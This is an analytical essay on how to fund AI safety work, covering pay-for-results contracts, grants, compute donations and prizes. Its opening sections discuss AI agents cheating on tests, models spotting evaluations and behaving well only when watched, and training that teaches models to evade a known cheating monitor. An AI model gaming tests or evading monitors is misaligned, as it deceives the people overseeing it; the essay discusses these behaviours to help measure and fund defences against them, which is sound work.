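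On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that covers reward hacking and other hazards. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

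Suppose a government offers $20 million to a developer whose current model cheats in half of its runs, if the next model cheats in no more than 2%. At that rate, an agent with 50 opportunities to cheat each day would still cheat about once a day. OpenAI reached 0.8% without this contract, so the government first has to ask whether this developer would have caught up anyway. The baseline should also be the rate of a model that was on sale before the government announced the money, because otherwise developers would have a reason to start from a bad one.

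**Training on the test.** If all 25 scenarios count equally, a developer whose model always cheats in one of them can cut its cheating rate by four percentage points by fixing only that one. The tester should write new scenarios after the developer has frozen the model, and cover many kinds of work. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models on ten kinds of task and found cheating rates of 11% for Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 78% for Grok 4.7. Opus cheated far less than the other two in both tests, but the tests differ on which of those two cheated more. In *CheatBench*, Opus cheated on 62% of the mathematical research tasks and on none in five other categories, so the contract should set a ceiling for each category as well as for the average.

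**Behaving well only when watched.** *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one about 89% of the time, and the newest model in each company's family did best. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls safety measured under test conditions an optimistic upper bound. Being able to spot tests doesn't show that a model uses that ability, and Phan and colleagues found no less cheating in runs where agents voiced suspicion. The payer can still guard against models behaving well only in tests by having the tester check a sample of real use, with customers' consent, and by holding back part of the money until the rates of bad behavior in tests and real use agree.

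A developer can make an agent appear to cheat less by changing the set-up for the test. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and passes it instructions. When Phan and colleagues moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own harness to a general one, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt often reduced cheating considerably, so a developer could add that line only for the test. The contract should require testing the product as sold, with its ordinary instructions, and testing it in at least one harness that the developer didn't choose.

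The payer also has to decide whether it is buying a model that is safe by itself or a filter around the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test that renews its questions, gave two models perfect scores entirely because a filter blocked the prompts before they reached the model. Such a filter protects customers, but it protects nobody if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter.

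An agent can avoid cheating by giving up on hard tasks. Phan and colleagues found that two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer opportunities to cheat than current agents and took fewer of those they found. Unless the payer requires a minimum rate of honestly completed tasks, it might reward a worse agent.

A developer that trains a model against a known cheating monitor may teach the model to avoid detection, so the tester should keep the monitor secret and have people review a sample of runs. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to find cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching cheating in programming tasks and found an AI judge very effective in clear cases.

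A model can pass the test by luck. One that really cheats 4% of the time has a 23% chance of cheating no more than twice in 100 runs, which would earn the developer the $20 million. If the developer submits five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 73%. With a single submission and 1,000 runs, the chance of passing at the same 2% limit falls below one in a thousand, provided the runs cover many different situations and don't just repeat the same 25 situations.

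A simple rate also counts a copied answer and a break-in as one cheat each, so a developer could lower the rate by removing the trivial cases and leaving the dangerous ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore severity. The contract could treat any attack on an outside system as failure, whatever the overall rate.

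The payer should choose and pay the tester. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest, but it also does private evaluations for developers. The payer should also have the test audited before signing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a system that uses coding agents to look for exploitable flaws in benchmarks, and a payer could run a similar audit. Even then, as Phan and colleagues say of their own test, a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities that the testers planted. The government would be paying for a lower rate on a good test, which is probably worth something, but it shouldn't claim that the model is honest.

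### Does safety research speed up AI?

Some critics object to much of this spending even when developers follow through on it. People prefer competent assistants, so training a model to satisfy them also makes it more competent. Ren and colleagues make a similar case against much work on *scalable oversight*, the study of ways to supervise AI systems whose output people can't fully check. Developers will need better feedback to train their next models, so this research may remove an obstacle to more powerful AI.

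One reply is that what a system can do differs from how well people can direct it, and that safety work improves the latter. Ren and colleagues distrust such verbal distinctions because scores on the standard tests of whether models satisfy people mostly correlated with general ability. But their data don't prove the objection either, because a correlation across models doesn't show that a technique for raising the safety score makes a model more capable.

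A payer can test that more directly by taking one model, applying the technique, and measuring safety and general ability before and after. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making such comparisons, since researchers have dropped similar norms before, but a contract can make payment depend on one.

Choosing neglected work also avoids much of the problem, since developers already pay for techniques that make their products much better. That leaves work with a large safety benefit and a small effect on general ability. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, gives the example that better Python programming is a general capability, while skill with TransformerLens, a tool for studying the insides of models, removes a specific obstacle to safety research. The objection seems strong against paying for general training methods and weak against paying for tests or verification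 devices. For work in between, a payer has to weigh a small acceleration against a reduction in risk, and nobody can measure either very well.

### Steering developers without paying them

A good test can influence developers even when no money depends on the result. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that its tracker will start a "race to the top", according to iAfrica, but the tracker is only days old and there is no evidence yet that this has happened. BlueDot Impact estimates that about half of the evaluations published with major models measure general ability and the other half measure dangerous abilities. It wants tests for helpful abilities, such as defending networks or speeding up vaccine work.

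Funders can go further and supply the training material. In a *training environment*, a model attempts tasks in a simulated workplace, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the ones that scored well. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI, and several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. At that price, a foundation could commission 1,000 tasks for $200,000 to $2 million and offer them to every developer. Each developer would pay for its own computing power, which one start-up estimates at roughly $2,400 per task.

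Poor tasks could do harm, because a model can learn to exploit a flaw in the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such exploitation as the most important sign of quality. The funder also has to keep a secret set of tasks for measurement, since developers will have trained on the public set.

Developers still decide which tasks to use. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers concentrate on work that is valuable and easy to quantify. Free tasks make work easier to quantify but not more valuable to developers. A developer that already sells security products may well use free tasks on repairing software flaws, but it has much less reason to use computing power on tasks about treaty verification. The payer will probably have to offer money for that work.

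## Grants of money and computing power

Grants are the most common way to pay for neglected work and the main kind of push funding. If the project fails, the researcher still earns a salary and the funder loses its money, so the funder has to choose good people and trust them to work hard.

### When paying in advance is cheaper

Suppose a study costs $1 million and has a one-in-four chance of success. A funder that gives grants to capable teams will spend $4 million on average for each success. A funder that pays only for success must also offer at least $4 million, because a team expects to fail three times out of four. It will usually have to offer more, since the team must find the $1 million itself and may lose it. If it offers 50% more, each success costs $6 million.

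Grants also waste money when they go to teams that turn out to be unable to do the work, or that lose interest once the money has arrived. If a share *s* of grant money reaches capable teams that try hard, each success costs $4 million divided by *s*. The grant is cheaper as long as *s* is above 4/6, or two-thirds. In general, *s* has to exceed 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the premium that researchers demand for taking the risk and raising the money.

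A university group with no savings might want a premium of 100%, in which case a funder should give grants if it chooses well more than half the time. A frontier developer can easily finance a $1 million study. If its premium is 10%, the funder would have to choose well more than 91% of the time for a grant to be the better option, and the developer is also more likely to have done the study anyway. Grants therefore suit academics and nonprofits better than they suit large companies.

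The comparison applies only when both sides can agree on what success is, and for much alignment research they can't. For example, nobody can write down in advance what would count as understanding why models deceive people, so a grant may be the only practical way to pay for such research.

Sometimes the funder also knows whom it wants to fund. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist of UK AISI. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. An open competition would have taken longer and might well have selected him anyway.

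### Energy start-ups just above and below the line

The best evidence that grants help people who can't finance themselves comes from another field. The US Department of Energy gives small technology firms $150,000 to test an idea, and the winners can later apply for about $1 million more. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many awards there will be. Firms just above the cut-off are probably much like those just below it, so *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared what happened to the two groups afterwards.

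The first grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Winners also produced more patents and were more likely to earn revenue, and the effects were larger for firms that had more trouble raising money. Howell concluded that the grants worked by paying for prototypes, and that the government's endorsement probably mattered little to investors. The $1 million grants did much less, leading to some extra patents but no clear gain in investment.

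Each $150,000 grant raised a firm's chance of attracting investors by nine percentage points, so the department spent about $1.7 million for each additional firm that attracted them. Most safety research has no such investors. That weakens the case for using small grants to help projects attract private money, because a successful pilot study of deceptive models will need another grant. It also weakens the case against large grants, because the department's strongest firms could turn to private money by the time they qualified for $1 million, while an alignment laboratory usually can't.

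### Choosing the terms

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Neither condition concerns findings, so the whole sum is push funding. The conditions let the funder hold back about a third of the money until it knows whether the organisation can use it. The announcement gives no targets, and although hires are easy to count, a laboratory can hire faster by lowering its standards.

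UK AISI spread its money more widely. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 and has raised £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. OpenAI committed $7.5 million of that, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first grants went to 60 projects in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science, which works out at about £450,000 each. Spreading money this way makes sense for a funder that doesn't know which idea will work. Resolution instead wants to concentrate resources on a critical mass of researchers who work closely together and have plenty of computing power. It thinks that superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years and that academic work moves too slowly to keep up. Concentration also makes one funder's judgement matter more, and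 Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start.

Shorter grants let a funder reconsider its support more often. In June 2026 Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call worth up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents behave together. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charitable arm and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Projects last one or two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that Schmidt Sciences pays for one year at a time and renews a grant only if the project makes progress. Some universities can't hire a researcher with only one year of guaranteed funding, so Schmidt Sciences will pay for several years at once where a rule requires it.

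In the same call, Schmidt Sciences asks applicants whether a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. This is the right question, but applicants benefit from answering yes. The rule that companies can join a project but can't lead one probably does more to protect additionality, because it keeps out many applicants that might have done the work with their own money. Schmidt Sciences also limits overheads to 10% of the total, so more of the money reaches the research, but a university with higher actual overheads has to find the difference elsewhere.

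A funder that wants a public good should normally require publication, unless the details would help someone cause harm. In *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Frontier Model Forum promised in 2024 to put research outcomes on a public website. The forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its fund of just over $10 million also has philanthropic backers. The fund paid only for research on model versions that companies had already deployed. That rule makes results easier for others to check, but it excludes unreleased models, where a dangerous tendency might first appear.

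It also matters who chooses the fund's grantees. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, ran the fund until Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* confirms that the forum has managed the money directly since then, so the developers' association now chooses the researchers who will study its members' models. At UK AISI, staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability. They helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

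The 41 shortlisted projects that were not funded would make a useful comparison group. UK AISI could follow all 101 shortlisted projects for a few years and see how many of the rejected teams did the work anyway. With so few projects, it would detect only a large difference, but it would learn more about how much of the work depended on the grants than it could from the grantees' own reports.

### Gifts of computing power

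Experiments on large models need chips, and many academics have too few. A company that sells chips or access to models can help by giving away its own product. The stated value of such a gift is usually more than it costs the giver and may be more than it is worth to the recipient.

On 14 October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia pledged computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $50 million a year would buy 20 million hours, or about 2,300 chips running all year. At $5 it would buy half as many. Nvidia will pay for access through its British cloud partners but has not yet settled the providers or commercial terms, so it is not yet known how much research the pledge will fund.

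Most of the computing power will go to the wider British safety and security research community. Some will go to Imperial College London and two new laboratories, including BOLD, which the University of Oxford leads. UKRI, the British government's main research funder, is giving each laboratory about £8 million at first. It wants BOLD to find alternatives to today's methods that need less data and computing power, are more open and serve people's needs better. Only the last aim is clearly safety work. Nvidia says it will dedicate the computing power to safety and security, so whoever allocates it will have to decide whether a more efficient way of training agents qualifies.

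The largest gift of model credits (prepaid use of a company's AI models) is for biosecurity. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, all for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments, but it will not study alignment. OpenAI's £100 million covers computing power as well as credits, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, and Anthropic's share also includes technical support. The government is putting in £100 million and separately giving UK AISI another £120 million.

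Suppose a laboratory would have spent £3 million on these models and receives £10 million in credits. It can now spend that £3 million on staff or equipment. The other £7 million in credits covers extra use that the laboratory didn't think worth buying, so it is worth less than £7 million to the laboratory. The laboratory can't pay a biologist with credits. Government cash for the new lab helps pay for staff, but some other schemes offer much less cash than credit. Scientific American reports that OpenAI committed $1 million in total to a set of biosecurity grants and made each recipient eligible for up to $1 million in credits.

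Small grants of computing credit can show whether an idea is worth pursuing. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 of credit on Tinker, the company's service for further training models, for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. One suggested project is to train a model in defensive computer security and measure how much better it also gets at attacks. A university group could do a first version of this project with a doctoral student and $50,000 of computing power.

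| Programme | Total | Most for one recipient | What recipients get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160m | $160m | Money for staff and computing power |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | £27m | £1m | Money, computing credits and expert advice |
| Multi-agent call (Cooperative AI Foundation) | up to $10m | $1m | Money |
| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | over $10m since 2023 | no published limit | Money |
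| Nvidia's British pledge | $250m over five years | not yet settled | Computing power |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (HM Treasury) | up to £200m | all of it | Model credits and computing power |
| Thinking Machines' grants | no published total | $50,000 | Credits for Tinker |

### Too few people to judge proposals

Informal estimates put the number of full-time AI safety grant-makers at between 30 and 60 worldwide. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, says that a newly hired grant-maker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The post is a recruitment notice, so it may overstate the job's importance, but the funder's own account supports the order of magnitude. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for work on global catastrophic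 risks date from this year, and the Resolution grant alone is more than $100 million.

A large sum per grant-maker doesn't prove that there are too few grant-makers, since one person can approve a very large grant to a team they know well. By one rough count, about 1,400 people work in the field, or 28 for each of 50 grant-makers, which doesn't seem like a shortage. But the count leaves out people who would move into the field if somebody paid them, and grant-makers spend part of their time finding those people. The relevant figure is the number of good projects that funders have no time to examine, and nobody seems to have measured it.

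The shortage of grant-makers will probably get worse. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports a forecast that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies have sold shares to the public. If 1% went to AI safety, that would be $370 million to $1 billion a year. If each grant-maker handled $30 million a year, the field would need 12 to 33 more of them. Hiring that many is manageable, but it would be a large increase for so small a profession, and good judges of alignment research are often good alignment researchers themselves.

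Critics also say that decisions take more than four months, which is true of some funders but not others. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Safety Fund's second call closed in January 2025. The fund named the 11 winners, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that December (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Its administrator closed halfway through, which probably explains part of the delay. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, although it is about 30 times as large as that whole round. Coefficient Giving says it has shortened its investigations and lets the staff closest to a project make more of the decisions.

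Funders also save time when they already know the applicant, but favouring people they know is less fair to everyone else. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the biggest funder in the field usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications. Success with one funder can also make it easier to get money from the next. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among FAR.AI's supporters, and FAR.AI also won a grant from the AI Safety Fund in 2025. An outsider can't easily tell whether these funders each recognised good work or copied one another.

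An open call reaches more people. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded about one in 13. UK AISI announced another round for summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers deciding whether to leave another field need to know that the next call will happen. A funder could help by running smaller calls at fixed times, with written criteria and standard terms. Prizes would remove much of the need to judge in advance who will succeed.

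### Higher pay instead of more research

Even a well-chosen grant can fund less research than its size suggests. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a new scientist takes years, so if funders offer more money for the same people, part of it raises their pay instead of funding more research.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American survey data on wages from the late 1960s to the early 1990s. He compared rises and falls in federal research spending with the incomes of scientists and engineers. When spending rose, so did their pay, especially in occupations close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He estimated that, because of these pay rises, the usual measures of how much research government money buys may be 30% to 50% too high. A funder that thinks it has bought 10%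 more research would then have bought only about 7% to 8% more. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for firms that get no government money, so they do less of it.

The study relies on changes in one country, often related to defence, and other factors that affect pay can change at the same time. The mechanism still seems likely to apply to AI safety, where experienced researchers are scarce and frontier developers bid for them. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it can't match the shares that frontier developers offer.

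Higher pay isn't necessarily wasted. If it attracts someone who was making models more capable, the funder gains a safety researcher and capabilities work slows slightly. If it attracts a mathematician who had never worked on AI, the field grows. But if Resolution hires from another safety nonprofit, most of the gain is that nonprofit's loss. A funder could therefore ask a grantee where its new staff worked before, which is easy to report and a better measure of additionality than the number of people hired.

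### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do research could ease this limit, because a funder can buy computing power without waiting for anyone to finish a doctorate. Resolution argues that the most capable models can now make non-trivial progress in theoretical research. It plans to spend part of its grant on "semiautomated research", in which people direct AI systems that do much of the reasoning.

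Suppose 40 cents of each extra dollar spent on salaries goes into higher pay. A funder that spends $100 million on salaries then gets $60 million worth of extra work. If it spends half on computing power instead, it gets $30 million worth of extra work and $50 million of computing, or $80 million in all. This assumes the funder is too small to push up the price of chips, which is reasonable when data-centre investment runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It also assumes that a dollar of computing produces as much useful research as a dollar of human work, which is much less certain.

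More computing power adds useful research only while people can check the results. Suppose 20 researchers can each direct and check five AI-run studies a month. More computing power lets them do more research until they reach 100 studies a month. Beyond that, it produces unchecked drafts, much as Anthropic's models find software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. The funder then has to hire more people, and pay goes up again.

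Resolution concentrates on theory because it sees more ways to tell whether a result is right there than in experiments that aim to raise a score. That is plausible for machine-checked proofs, but much less so for a question such as whether a new training method makes a model honest. A convincing but wrong AI-written paper on that question could do harm, because a developer might rely on the paper's conclusion.

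Automated research also changes what counts as neglected. Frontier developers have the best models and by far the most chips, so they can automate the safety work they want before an outside funder can. An outside funder can therefore achieve more by paying for work on questions that developers have little reason to study. Waiting can also save money. If the cost of an AI-run study halves each year, a study that costs $1 million today will cost $500,000 next year, and a funder should pay the higher price only if it needs the answer sooner.

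A grant for automated research should release computing power in stages, as the conditional part of Resolution's grant could. The funder could tie each stage to the number of earlier results that people outside the organisation have checked, and would also have to pay those people.

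## Prizes and milestone payments

A prize is the simplest form of pull funding. The funder announces what it wants and pays whoever achieves it first, or whoever has done best by a deadline. Milestone payments work the same way but divide the reward into several sums, each for a harder result than the last.

Delaney gives three conditions that favour a prize. The winner should be hard to predict, because if one team is the obvious choice, a funder can give it a grant instead. The result should be easy to check. Publicity should be possible and welcome, since people will work for fame as well as money. The last condition rules out some sensitive work, such as research on which pathogens a model could help to build.

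### What a prize has to pay

Suppose a team can spend $2 million for a 20% chance of success. If nobody else enters, the team breaks even on average with a $10 million prize, because 20% of $10 million is $2 million.

Competition raises that figure because a team can succeed and still lose to a rival. If five such teams enter and their chances are independent, there is a 33% chance that all five fail (0.8⁵) and a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Together they spend $10 million, so the prize has to be about $14.9 million ($10 million divided by 0.67).

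| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Total spending | Break-even prize | What success must be worth to justify the last team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 4 | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 49% | 6 | 12.3 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 67% | 10 | 14.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 89% | 20 | 22.4 | 74.5 |

*Money in millions of dollars.*

The last column shows the cost of duplicated effort. The fifth team raises the chance of success only from 59% to 67%, so its $2 million is well spent only if success is worth more than $24.4 million. If success is worth $14.9 million and the funder offers exactly that, five teams will enter, and their spending will use up the whole expected gain. With two teams, the expected gain after spending would be about $1.4 million.

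The usual remedy is to limit entry with a fee or a shortlist. But Challenge Works (2026), a British organiser of prizes, summarises a study of 9,661 software contests in which extra entrants reduced each entrant's effort and raised the chance that the best entry would be very good. Extra entrants improved the overall result when a problem drew on several fields and worsened it when the problem was simple.

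With five teams, the funder pays $10 million on average, the same as for five grants of $2 million. If all five teams fail, the funder loses $10 million under grants but nothing under a prize, where the teams lose their own money instead. Each team has only about a 13% chance of being paid.

In return, the funder doesn't have to judge the teams. Against four rivals like those above, a team's expected winnings are $10 million times its chance of success. A team with a 30% chance expects $3 million and enters, while a team with a 10% chance expects $1 million and stays out. This works only if teams judge their chances fairly well, but they usually know more about those chances than a grant-maker does.

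Cautious small teams need a much larger prize. Suppose a team has $5 million in savings and values every doubling of its wealth equally, a common way for economists to model caution. To enter alone, it would want a prize of about $36 million instead of the break-even $10 million. A company worth $1 billion with the same attitude would want about $10.04 million. A team with no savings can't enter without a backer, and one who wants to double its money on average raises the required prize to $20 million. A cash prize with no other support therefore favours frontier developers over universities and nonprofits, the reverse of what most safety funders want.

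### Paying for partial results

Milestone payments reduce how much a team has to risk at once. Suppose the same $2 million job has two stages that cost $1 million each. The first succeeds 40% of the time, and if it does, the second succeeds half the time. A team that stops if the first stage fails spends $1.4 million on average, so a single final prize has to be $7 million for the team to break even on average. The funder could instead pay $2.5 million for the first stage and $2 million for the second. Its average payment is still $1.4 million, but the team never has more than $1 million at stake. The funder takes on some of the risk, since it will sometimes pay for a first stage and then see the second fail.

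Delaney also sees such payments as a way to reduce duplicated work. Contestants have a reason to hide early findings, failed approaches and useful tools from each other, but a prize for a partial result, or even for a promising failure, can require the winner to publish. In the example, the other teams could then skip the first stage and save $1 million each.

### The ZEW proposal

The most detailed plan for milestone payments in AI safety comes from the German economic research institute ZEW. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) proposed that the European Union pay the first developer whose model reaches each of a series of safety levels. Other developers could still compete for the next level. Firms, universities and other institutions could take part, using any technical approach. The EU might limit the scheme to European participants or require participants to publish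 their models.

The idea is modeled on how developers raised money for larger models. Investors paid billions partly because of scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's size and training data and its performance. Rehse and colleagues hope milestones would lead developers to a similarly predictable path for safety. Nobody knows whether such a path exists, but the scheme pays nothing if it doesn't.

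Each milestone needs a safety measure and a performance measure, because a model that refuses to answer anything is safe but useless. For safety, several groups of testers would try to make the model misbehave, and others would check their findings. For performance, the brief suggests public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Both measures can be gamed in the ways already described for a contract on cheating. The brief's example of a safety measure, whether a model gets its facts right when asked to, has a different weakness because customers already pay for factual accuracy.

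The EU would next set the size of each reward. It would announce that it intended to commit significant funding, and developers would register, since only registered developers could win the reward for the next milestone. The EU would then ask a random selection of them for the smallest reward that would make them try to reach it first. If five firms answered $8 million, $12 million, $15 million, $40 million and $90 million, a reward of $15 million should attract three of them.

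Firms have a reason to exaggerate the reward they need. To discourage this, the survey would also ask what they would pay for an advanced computer chip, then offer each firm chips at the price named by another firm that had asked for a similar reward. Economists call this choice-matching. The brief assumes that firms with expensive research plans both need larger rewards and value chips more. Suppose a firm that needs $10 million values a chip at $30,000, and firms that need $30 million value one at $40,000. If the first firm claimed to need $30 million, it would be offered chips at $40,000 each, $10,000 more than it values them. The brief says firms would ideally have to buy at the offered price, since otherwise they could decline.

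This might work in a classroom experiment, but it seems an unreliable way to spend public money. If the firm has a 20% chance of winning and expects its exaggeration to add $5 million to the reward, the lie is worth an average of $1 million to the firm. If the firm loses $10,000 on each chip, the EU would have to make it buy more than 100 chips to outweigh that gain.

A firm can lie in the other direction, understating what it would pay, to get cheap chips. The only deterrent is that a low answer may reduce the reward, which doesn't matter to a firm that doesn't plan to compete. Chips also have a market price. A firm that can buy as many as it wants for $30,000 each is unlikely to offer more, however expensive its research is, and if every firm names the same price, the matching has no effect.

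Each firm's answer will also depend on how many rivals it expects. In the entry calculation, the same team would truthfully answer $10 million if it expected no competitors and $14.9 million if it expected four.

Rehse and colleagues recognise that firms may misunderstand the mechanism or collude to push rewards up. Collusion would be worse than ordinary price-fixing, because firms that all claimed to need a large reward and to put a low value on chips would get both the large reward and the cheap chips. Surveying a random selection of firms offers little protection when only a handful of frontier developers could win. Rehse and colleagues think careful design could reduce these problems, and that imprecise information about rewards is better than none. They also advise setting rewards on the high side if in doubt. This is reasonable if safety is worth far more than the prize, but it weakens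 the case for such an elaborate survey.

### The case for prizes in AI safety

Delaney (2026) gives further reasons to offer prizes, particularly for donors who became rich from AI companies. They may expect their investments to grow quickly, so a prize they pay in a few years could cost them less than half as much as a grant today. By then they may also have AI systems that can help judge the entries, saving time for the few people who can assess safety research. Some researchers are also wary of taking money from employees of AI companies, and a prize with published criteria and independent judges would put some distance between the researchers and the donors.

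A reader of Delaney's essay objected to the argument about investment returns. If everybody expects to double their money in a year, an entrant values $1 million now as much as $2 million next year, and the donor gains nothing by waiting. If the lone team from the entry calculation receives the prize a year after spending its $2 million, and could have earned 10% on that money, it needs an $11 million prize. A donor who expects to double its money has to set aside $5.5 million today. If the team also expects to double its money, it needs a $20 million prize, and the donor has to set aside $10 million, the same as if it had paid at once.

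The objection is correct, so the saving depends on who enters. An academic with savings in a bank account may accept a later payment for little extra money, but a frontier developer, or an investor who would otherwise buy shares in one, will not. Delaney also says that the money must be held somewhere with almost no risk of bankruptcy, because nobody will work for years towards a prize that may not be there. That is hard to combine with investments that might double in a year. A donor could hold a safe reserve for the whole prize, but would then give up much of the expected gain.

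Delaney lists the waste and secrecy already described among the drawbacks of prizes. A prize may also draw people away from more important work that has no prize. Using expert judges instead of a fixed test avoids some gaming, but it takes up the judges' time.

For these reasons, Delaney rejects a single huge prize for solving alignment. Progress will probably come in small steps, which such a prize wouldn't reward even if a diverse panel had to agree that the problem was solved. A prize for *AI control*, the study of ways to stay safe even if a model is trying to cause harm, is more promising. Contestants would build a supervisor out of a weak model, and win if it caught a stronger model's harmful actions often enough within a fixed computing budget.

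### How four large prizes turned out

In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 142-mile desert course. No vehicle finished. The agency doubled the prize, and in 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, with Stanford University's in first place. Leaders of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams later ran the Google project that became the driverless taxi company Waymo.

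Researchers have also compared the 2005 contestants with similar scientists who didn't take part. According to *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, taking part raised the number of different co-authors a scientist had each year by 31% over the following decade. This is good evidence the contest brought people together, but it doesn't show how much sooner driverless cars arrived.

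A demonstration can meet every condition of a prize and still be far from a working industry. The $10 million Ansari X Prize, for the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft to space twice within two weeks, drew 26 teams and was won in October 2004. Challenge Works reports that 18 of the teams were outsiders to the industry, and that the winner secured a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic soon afterwards. Yet *Eyes no longer on the prize* (Foust, 2018) found that no company had flown people on a commercial suborbital flight in the 13 years since.

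The Google Lunar X Prize offered $30 million in all, including $20 million for the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. It expired in March 2018, after ten years and several extensions, without any team launching. Lack of money was a large part of the problem. One finalist, TeamIndus, had done 80% to 85% of the technical work on its lander but was only 50% to 60% of the way through raising funds. Another, SpaceIL, still needed $7.5 million a few months before the deadline. The organisers had already paid teams more than $5 million for milestones, according to AP's *Google Lunar XPRIZE Competition Ends After 10 Years, With No Winner*, or more than $6 million, according to Foust. These payments were useful but clearly too small to finance a mission.

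The $100 million carbon removal prize did have winners. XPRIZE (2025), the foundation that ran all these X Prizes, gave $50 million to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on farmland, where the rock absorbs carbon dioxide as it weathers. Three runners-up shared $28 million, and two other projects got $1 million each. The foundation also paid $15 million for early demonstrations and $5 million to student teams. Each of the main winners had to remove more than 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the final year, a target that suits a prize because judges can measure it.

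Organisers can pay for progress even when the main goal proves too hard. In September 2026, XPRIZE (2026) ended an $11 million wildfire-fighting competition by awarding $4.55 million for what it called meaningful progress towards the goal. Such awards help entrants, but those who expect them have less reason to aim for the full result.

### Money raised for each dollar of prize

Supporters of prizes often cite how much private money a prize attracts relative to its value. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* lists examples ranging from 2 to 50 times the prize, without checking them, and guesses that a large prize typically attracts 2 to 10 times its value.

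In the entry calculation, five teams that care only about winning $14.9 million spend $10 million in total, or $0.67 for each dollar of prize. If entrants want only the cash and judge their chances correctly, they can't on average spend more together than the prize. At a ratio of 10, then, at least nine-tenths of the spending had some other cause, such as a future market, prestige or overconfidence. The prize may have created the prestige, but the market might have attracted investors without the prize.

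| Prize | Purse | Figure that supporters cite | Ratio | A narrower count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | $10m | over $100m of research spending | 10 | Another estimate puts the ratio at 40 |
| Google Lunar | $30m | over $300m of investment and other revenue | 10 | About 7 without one large investment |
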